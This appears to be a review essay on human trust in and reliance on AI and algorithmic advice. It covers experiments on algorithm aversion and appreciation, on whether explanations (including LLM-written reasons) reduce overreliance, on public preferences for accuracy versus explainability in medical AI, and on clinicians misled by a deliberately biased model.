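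*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of error in a driving simulator. Thirty people each took 16 drives along a foggy road, playing a word game until the car approached a junction. The car then reported whether it had detected an obstacle and recommended braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to decide. The car was right every time for ten participants, 75 per cent of the time for another ten, and half the time for the rest.

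Average trust fell with the car's reliability, from 4.05 to 3.40 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. Participants followed the car's recommendation on 100, 76 and 52 per cent of drives, almost exactly as often as it was right. They could see the junction for themselves, and they made the correct choice on 98 per cent of drives. Anyone who always chooses correctly will agree half the time with a car that is right half the time, whether or not they trust it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, following the recommendation therefore mostly measured the car's accuracy, although they regard it as one of the best behavioural signs of trust.

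Before each drive, a message on a screen described the car's reliability in positive or negative terms. At the middle level, the message gave the car either a relatively high chance of success or a relatively low chance of failure. The wording made no significant difference to trust, which averaged 3.47 with the positive version and 3.56 with the negative. In interviews, several participants said they had not noticed a difference. Both versions were vague, and one participant wanted to know what the adverbs meant. More specific information can help. In a combat simulation, 24 people identified targets with an aid of varying reliability, and those who knew its reliability level adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than those who did not.

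Li and colleagues also report slightly higher trust in false-alarm events (3.57) than in miss events (3.46), contrary to most earlier work, and suggest that people feared hitting a pedestrian more than stopping unnecessarily. Several details cast doubt on this result. An "event" was a situation in which that error could occur, so the averages include drives on which the car was right. The largest gap, 4.19 against 3.98, was among participants whose car never made an error. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of event could end in a collision. It also gives the same test statistic for error type and for wording, but calls only the effect of error type significant. The effect of reliability is much larger and easier to believe, even with only ten people in each group.

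### Algorithm aversion

The students at Cameron University had started with high expectations of their aid, and its errors disappointed them. A person's errors might have disappointed them just as much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) compared how people react to errors by a statistical model and by a human forecaster.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and used real application data to predict how well business students had done. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, a third made their own and saw both sets of results, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of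 the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in three more studies. In two of these, with 410 and 1,036 people, the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, and the participants' average error was nearly twice the model's. In the other, 354 people chose between the model and a previous participant, so the effect doesn't depend on pride in one's own forecasts. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen its results.

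Seeing the model's results reduced confidence in the model in all four of these studies, whereas seeing the human results reduced confidence in the human in only one. Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the largest study, the control group expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. People who had seen it perform expected about 15. Their expectations were more accurate, but they made worse choices because they were less inclined to use the model, which was still the better forecaster. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

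The remaining study varied the bonus rule for 206 people who had all seen both sets of results. When a forecast only had to be within 20 percentiles of the truth to earn the bonus, people were more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model stayed about the same. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

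Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A little control, like an explanation of the algorithm's errors, makes people more willing to use it, whether or not it is good.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice if they believed that an algorithm, rather than other people, had produced it. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured weight on advice:

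weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half of them read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Weight on advice, the fraction of the distance from first guess to advice that a participant moved, averaged 0.30 for the people's advice and 0.45 for the algorithm's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have moved to 149 with the people's advice and 152 with the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues found similar differences when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.21 against 0.37)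 and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.26 against 0.38). They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight than the people's.

People can show appreciation in this sense and still rely too little on an algorithm. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 participants. The best policy is to move about halfway towards one other person's guess, but almost all the way towards an average of 314. People gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it.

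### Whether seeing errors accounts for the difference

Logg and colleagues argue that their results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because their own participants had not seen the algorithm err. To check, they repeated the airline task without practice or feedback. Of the participants choosing between the algorithm and another person, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, as did 66 per cent of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. In the original studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform also either preferred it or were indifferent.

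The best evidence that errors matter comes from studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to see the model's results or not before everyone faced the same choice. But the people who saw the results learnt that the model made mistakes, how large they were, and how hard the task was, all at the same time. No group saw a model perform perfectly, so the studies can't separate the effect of errors from that of experience in general. Disappointment is still a likely cause, because the control group expected too much of the model.

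Errors do not fully explain how people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement. In the original study's airline task, people who received no feedback were roughly indifferent, but when Logg and colleagues repeated the task, two-thirds chose the algorithm over themselves. Neither group had seen an error. Errors also don't explain the gap between 88 and 66 per cent, which suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is really attachment to one's own judgement. The 81 per cent who bet on themselves in the soldier task may have been influenced by both the aid's errors and this attachment.

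Errors don't always turn people away, either. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer system than from a person, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. Logg and colleagues' own experiments didn't test whether this appreciation would survive errors, because participants got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy.

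How much weight people give to advice also depends on who receives it. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in American national security. As before, the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did.

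## Explanations added to an AI's advice

The students who searched for camouflaged soldiers got only a general explanation of their aid's mistakes, but many newer systems explain each piece of advice. Designers hope users will follow the advice when the explanation makes sense and reject it when it doesn't.

There are several ways to explain why a program has marked a shadow on a chest scan. A feature attribution highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output, for example by colouring the edge of the shadow red. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, the program would have classified the shadow as harmless if it had been three millimetres narrower. The program could also show similar examples, such as the five closest earlier scans with their biopsy results, or give written reasons, such as "the shadow has an irregular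 outline and has grown since last year". Experimenters have mostly tested feature attributions and written reasons.

### Reviews and law-school questions

By 2020 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time without help and 75 per cent with the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

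Two of the tasks were to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Each had 50 reviews, and the AI was right about 84 per cent of them. In pilot studies, people working alone were right about 87 per cent of the beer reviews and 85 per cent of the book reviews. The third task had 20 logical-reasoning questions, each with four options, from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 65 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for people in the pilot. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening about 100 remained in each condition. On the review tasks, participants learnt after each answer whether they had been right, and earned an extra bonus if they were right more than 90 per cent of the time, which they could not achieve just by following the AI.

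Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a feature attribution that highlighted influential words. The researchers found these words with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by removing words from the text and measuring how the model's output changes. One version highlighted only the words supporting the AI's verdict, and another also highlighted the words against it. An adaptive version added the words against the verdict only when the AI was less confident than usual. In another condition, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand. The researchers found no program that could explain the law questions well enough, so one of them wrote short explanations, including a supporting argument for each wrong answer.

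On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89 per cent, which was also better than the AI alone. When phrases supporting the AI's verdict were highlighted as well, accuracy was 88 per cent. No explanation produced significantly higher accuracy on any task than showing the recommendation and confidence alone, even when a researcher had chosen the phrases.

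The averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and the law questions, where explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. The book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and the researchers suggest that participants learned from such obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less.

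The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not improve their accuracy significantly, perhaps because people still had to work out the right answer themselves and catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes.

Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect what helped them. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the hand-picked explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, although the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. In the answers the researchers analysed about how participants had used the AI, only 17 people said they had used explanations to check its reasoning, and another 29 said they had used them to read faster.

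The confidence figure was a hard baseline to beat because it already gave people some sign of which advice to doubt. Explanations might show more benefit when compared with a recommendation that has no confidence figure. Even then, a simple percentage might work just as well.

### Accepting more advice without judging it better

A rise in acceptance can look like an improvement in judgement. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80. Its users accept 70 per cent of its advice, whether right or wrong. They therefore accept 56 of the 80 right answers and reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so their accuracy is 62 per cent.

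Now suppose that explanations raise acceptance to 85 per cent, again for right and wrong advice alike. Users accept 68 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones, so their accuracy rises to 71 per cent. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they catch half as many of the AI's mistakes as before, but an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped them judge the advice.

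If *a* is the share of advice that users accept, then the number of cases they get right is:

80*a* + 20(1 − *a*) = 20 + 60*a*

This is highest, at 80, when *a* is 1. Users who accept advice without distinguishing good from bad therefore cannot take the team above the AI's own 80 per cent, and those who reach that level have contributed nothing.

An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time gives four times as much right advice as wrong advice. To be more accurate than the AI, its users must therefore reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. Users who reject 60 per cent of the wrong advice and 10 per cent of the right advice would be right 84 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19 to 1.

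The same rise in acceptance lowers accuracy when the AI is usually wrong. If it were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, accuracy would fall from 46 to 43 per cent as acceptance rose from 70 to 85 per cent. An explanation that makes people accept advice more often will therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which cases the experimenter chose.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely study each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. One remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose, and researchers call such measures cognitive forcing.

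In one experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing a different one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each suggested substitute.

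Some participants had no AI, while others saw its advice and explanation immediately. One version of the immediate display also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these conditions with three forms of cognitive forcing. Participants either had to click to see the advice, make their own decision first and then have the chance to change it, or wait 30 seconds for the advice.

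When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice found the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people working on the same meals without an AI. With cognitive forcing, people found it 27 per cent of the time, so forcing prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy.

Over all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference: people were correct on 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without it. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy on those meals from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. People apparently rejected more good advice as well as more bad. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly describes such interventions as reducing overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

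The experiment does not show that explanations caused the fall from 49 to 8 per cent, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. Wrong advice might have misled people just as badly without one.

Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A designer who chose the version users preferred could therefore pick the one that misled them most. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may mainly benefit people who already enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of fully correct replacements among these people from 2 to 11 per cent. The rise among everyone else, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

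### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice about effort. Solving a problem or checking someone else's answer takes work, whereas accepting the answer takes almost none. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. The explanations in many earlier experiments probably didn't. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a meal takes about as much effort as estimating the calories directly.

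They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. The AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people scored alone in pilots. The explanation highlighted a path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

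The first study had 340 participants. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, but it reduced this overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. This fits the theory, since people can solve a small maze at a glance, so the highlighting saves them little work. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, although they had no independent measure of how hard a maze needed to be.

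In the second study, some participants read the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to follow it on the maze themselves. The list contained the same information as the highlighting but was tedious to check. People accepted wrong answers more often with the list than with the highlighting, and about as often as with no explanation. This suggests that people don't simply trust any AI that gives reasons.

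In a study of 114 people, overreliance was also lower when participants earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. But the blue line made errors very easy to spot, so this result is weak evidence about explanations whose flaws people have to find themselves.

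### Whether the answer can be checked at all

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For example, a person who sees a wall across the AI's proposed route can tell that the route is invalid, but many explanations don't contain such conclusive evidence.

In two examples, the explanation is highlighted text. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can accept the answer at once. In the second, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review to check the AI's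 judgment.

Large mazes are well suited to verification because they are slow to solve but quick to check. Fok and Weld compare them to NP-complete problems in computer science, which have the same property. A small change to the task can remove the advantage. If people had to say which of three exits was closest, a highlighted path to one of them wouldn't help much, because they would still have to find the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that highlighting the shortest path to each exit would help.

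For some questions, no explanation could let someone verify the AI's answer by the time the decision is due. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant cannot check whether that person will commit another crime. An explanation can still expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI can have plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Someone who rejects every badly explained answer will also reject some correct ones, since an AI can reach a correct answer for bad reasons.

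Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80 per cent of the time. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those and classifies the rest herself, so her accuracy rises to 82 per cent (10 + 0.8 × 90).

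To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that in 24 of them the explanations did not allow verification. In 21 of these, people working with an AI did not outperform whichever did better alone, the AI or people. In the other three they did, but they also did when given only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. In all five tasks where Fok and Weld judge that verification was possible, people given explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone.

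The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were available, which may have influenced their judgement. One of their five successes, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful, because an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed it among the studies that did not find complementary performance.

The three accounts are compatible. In the meals experiment, participants could check the AI's list of recognised ingredients against the photograph and notice that one was missing. Forcing them to think may have worked because a careful person could find the error. Thinking longer about highlighted words in a film review might help much less.

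### Reasons written by language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons for their answers even when nobody asks for them. These reasons can be convincing without describing what caused the answer. A model produces text that fits the question and what it has already written, and companies often train models on human ratings, which tend to favour detailed responses.

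For the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues chose a right or wrong answer to each question and asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. ChatGPT gave reasons for both kinds. Those reasons could not have caused the answers, which the researchers had already chosen, yet the responses were similar to those ChatGPT gave when asked only the question.

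Some models write out reasoning steps before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that people often take these reasoning traces as an account of how the model reached its answer, despite evidence that the traces do not faithfully represent the model's computations. Feature attributions can also mislead, because methods such as LIME only approximate the model they explain.

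For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. If an explanation shows a path that leads out of a maze, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit some other way. But an unfaithful explanation could mislead someone about when to trust the system in future. A doctor might believe her program responds to the outline of a shadow, when it responds to a label that one hospital prints on its scans. She would then have no reason to be wary of scans from another hospital.

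Kim and colleagues tested the effect of an AI's explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the eight questions correctly. Its response contained the answer alone, or added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

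| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Because Theta was right half the time, people who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score 50 per cent on average, however many they accepted. The design therefore avoids the misleading gain in the earlier example, where accuracy rose simply because people accepted more advice from a good AI.

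When people saw only Theta's answer, they scored below 50 per cent because they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is unsurprising given how the researchers had picked the questions. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases.

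Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, 65 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it also gave an explanation, 28 per cent did. The explanation also made people more confident in their own answers, most of which were wrong.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70 per cent of the time when it contained a contradiction. This suggests that some people read the explanations closely enough to notice, although 70 per cent is still a high rate of agreement with answers that their own explanations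 refute. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions might account for part of the gap.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* studied people who could not verify the AI's answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Only "dual explanation", which seems from its name to present two sides, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues, however, found no improvement in overall accuracy when they highlighted the evidence on both sides of a review.

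*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on LSAT questions. People who saw only the AI's answer followed it 62.5 per cent of the time when it was right and answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. The figures imply that the AI alone was right about 60 per cent of the time, so following it more often could not alone have raised accuracy to 72.5 per cent. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5 per cent.

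This contrasts with Bansal and colleagues' results on the same kind of question. They used explanations of at most two sentences and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer. A language model's longer argument for a wrong answer may give readers more chances to spot a bad step. An LSAT question also contains the information needed to check the reasoning, so the improvement fits Fok and Weld's theory. The failure of most explanations when people could not verify the answers fits it too.

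Results across the field remain mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tested explanations and other interventions with objective measures of appropriate reliance. It counts seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect.

Some of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring different things. *Justified or Just Convincing?* distinguishes explanations that help people predict how a model would respond to a different input from those that help them judge whether its present answer is correct. For example, an explanation could show a doctor that her program always reacts to irregular outlines without telling her whether a particular shadow is a tumour.

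### Sources and evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to sources, without an explanation, increased agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 per cent and reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 per cent. Explanations did not do both. When the response already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers back to 77 per cent.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people used the links in only about a quarter of the responses that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The links in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas language models sometimes invent references.

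In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Its verdicts were correct for half of the claims. To make the evidence easier to reach, the researchers let participants open two evidence documents without leaving the page. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw text that merely restated the verdict and percentage.

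Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People used wrong verdicts 39 per cent of the time with reasons for the verdict, 32 per cent with reasons for the certainty, and 36 per cent with neither. With only about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

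Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of decisions, more often than any other information, compared with 52 per cent for explanations. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, but the share was 83 per cent among those without written reasons and 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the evidence, which could be harmful if the explanation quoted the evidence selectively.

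Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. They also report that greater trust was associated with more use of the AI's verdicts across all participants, but with less use within each of the three groups. The two verdict results are hard to reconcile because the groups did not differ significantly in trust.

The documents did not identify their sources, so some participants found them hard to trust. These participants looked for other signs of quality and sometimes took statistics as a sign of credibility, although unreliable documents can also include statistics.

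Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may keep explanations from causing overreliance. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had the evidence. Comparing their results with Kim and colleagues' doesn't settle it either, because Kim's participants had to choose one of two answers, while Warren's could choose to do more research. That option let them reject a doubtful verdict without having to know the right one.

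## Medical AI: what the public asks for and what clinicians follow

In most of the experiments on explanations, the person who read the AI's reasons and made the decision was also the one affected by the result. In medicine, a doctor decides whether to follow the AI's advice, but the patient bears the consequences. Some researchers have asked the public what kind of medical AI they would accept, and others have tested what clinicians do with its advice.

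The surveys are mostly based on the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. A simple model that predicts an illness from age and weight is easy to explain, while a deep learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that its engineers cannot follow. But on some medical problems, a simple model does about as well as a complex one. When it doesn't, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

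### Ratings and trade-offs

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for the AI in each of 20 applications to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. In a later study, people rated explanations as more important when the stakes were higher and when the AI allocated something scarce.

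Participants could rate explanations as important without giving up any accuracy, so the researchers then asked them to trade one against the other. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, both in a study of 112 people and in another with a representative American sample of 1,344. They leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important. These results are compatible, because people may want both more when lives are at risk and still want accuracy most.

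The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. The published statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint in both studies, so answers varied widely. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however clear its reasons are. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have led people to value accuracy more.

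### Two citizens' juries

People who answer a question by moving a slider have little reason to think hard about their answer. In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing experts and debating a policy question before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two such juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who sat for five days.

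The jurors compared three systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which system to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and judging whether offenders would reoffend.

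| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: least accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: most accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Nearly all the jurors chose accuracy over an explanation in the two medical cases, but most accepted some loss of accuracy to get at least a partial explanation in the cases about hiring and reoffending. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. The jurors also doubted that there was a single best candidate for the AI to find, and some doubted that an AI could judge at all whether a person would reoffend.

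One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. The comparison doesn't cover patients whom the system passes over, who may want to know why. Another juror worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who use such systems, rather than from people affected by them. The jurors may therefore have had a more vivid sense of the harm a medical error can do.

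### What Danish respondents chose

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They asked 1,027 Danish adults to make 12 choices each, picking one of three imaginary hospital AI systems or rejecting all three. The systems differed in six attributes, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each attribute mattered to respondents.

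A physician's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8 per cent of the total weight. Explanation accounted for 27.3 per cent, testing for discrimination 14.8 per cent, and performance only 6.6 per cent. The kind of decision and the severity of the disease made up the rest.

Performance counted for so little partly because the researchers never offered a system that was worse than a doctor, assuming that no hospital would introduce one. Performance ranged only from "equally good" to "significantly better", while explanation ranged from as good as a doctor's to none at all. How much an attribute affects people's choices depends on how much it varies between the options, just as price hardly affects the choice of a flight when all the fares are within five pounds of each other.

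The narrow range doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the jurors. Ploug and colleagues also estimated how many points each feature added to or subtracted from a system's appeal. A system that was as good as a doctor but harder to understand would score −0.59 on those two attributes (−0.270 − 0.319). One that was significantly better but gave no explanation would score −0.57 (0.267 − 0.836). These systems resemble the juries' B and C, and their scores are almost equal, but across the two medical cases the jurors preferred C to B by 64 votes to 7. The jurors had heard days of evidence about what accuracy meant for patients, whereas the Danes were told only that a system was "significantly better".

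Making a physician responsible instead of the system added 3.8 points, almost as much as the 4.1-point difference between the best and worst levels of the other five attributes combined. Respondents may have assumed that a responsible doctor would catch the AI's mistakes, or they may have wanted a person to answer for those mistakes. Experiments can test whether doctors do catch them.

### A biased model with heatmaps

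The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan tested whether such a review works by examining whether explanations helped clinicians notice that a model was biased.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with those from a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw a feature attribution,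 shown as a coloured heatmap over the X-ray.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that were outside the lungs and unrelated to pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference of about two points between the biased model's results was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have offset more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

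This should have been a fairly easy test for explanations. Fok and Weld had used a lung diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung as an example of an obvious mistake that an explanation could expose. Jabbour accounts for the failure by saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Colour over the collarbone shows that the model used that area, but not that it was estimating the patient's age. Even a clinician who worked this out would learn only that the model's diagnosis had a bad basis. An 81-year-old can still have pneumonia, so the clinician would have to rely on her own judgement.

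Experienced specialists can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Real products are wrong far less often, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but does not show how much harm such advice does in a clinic.

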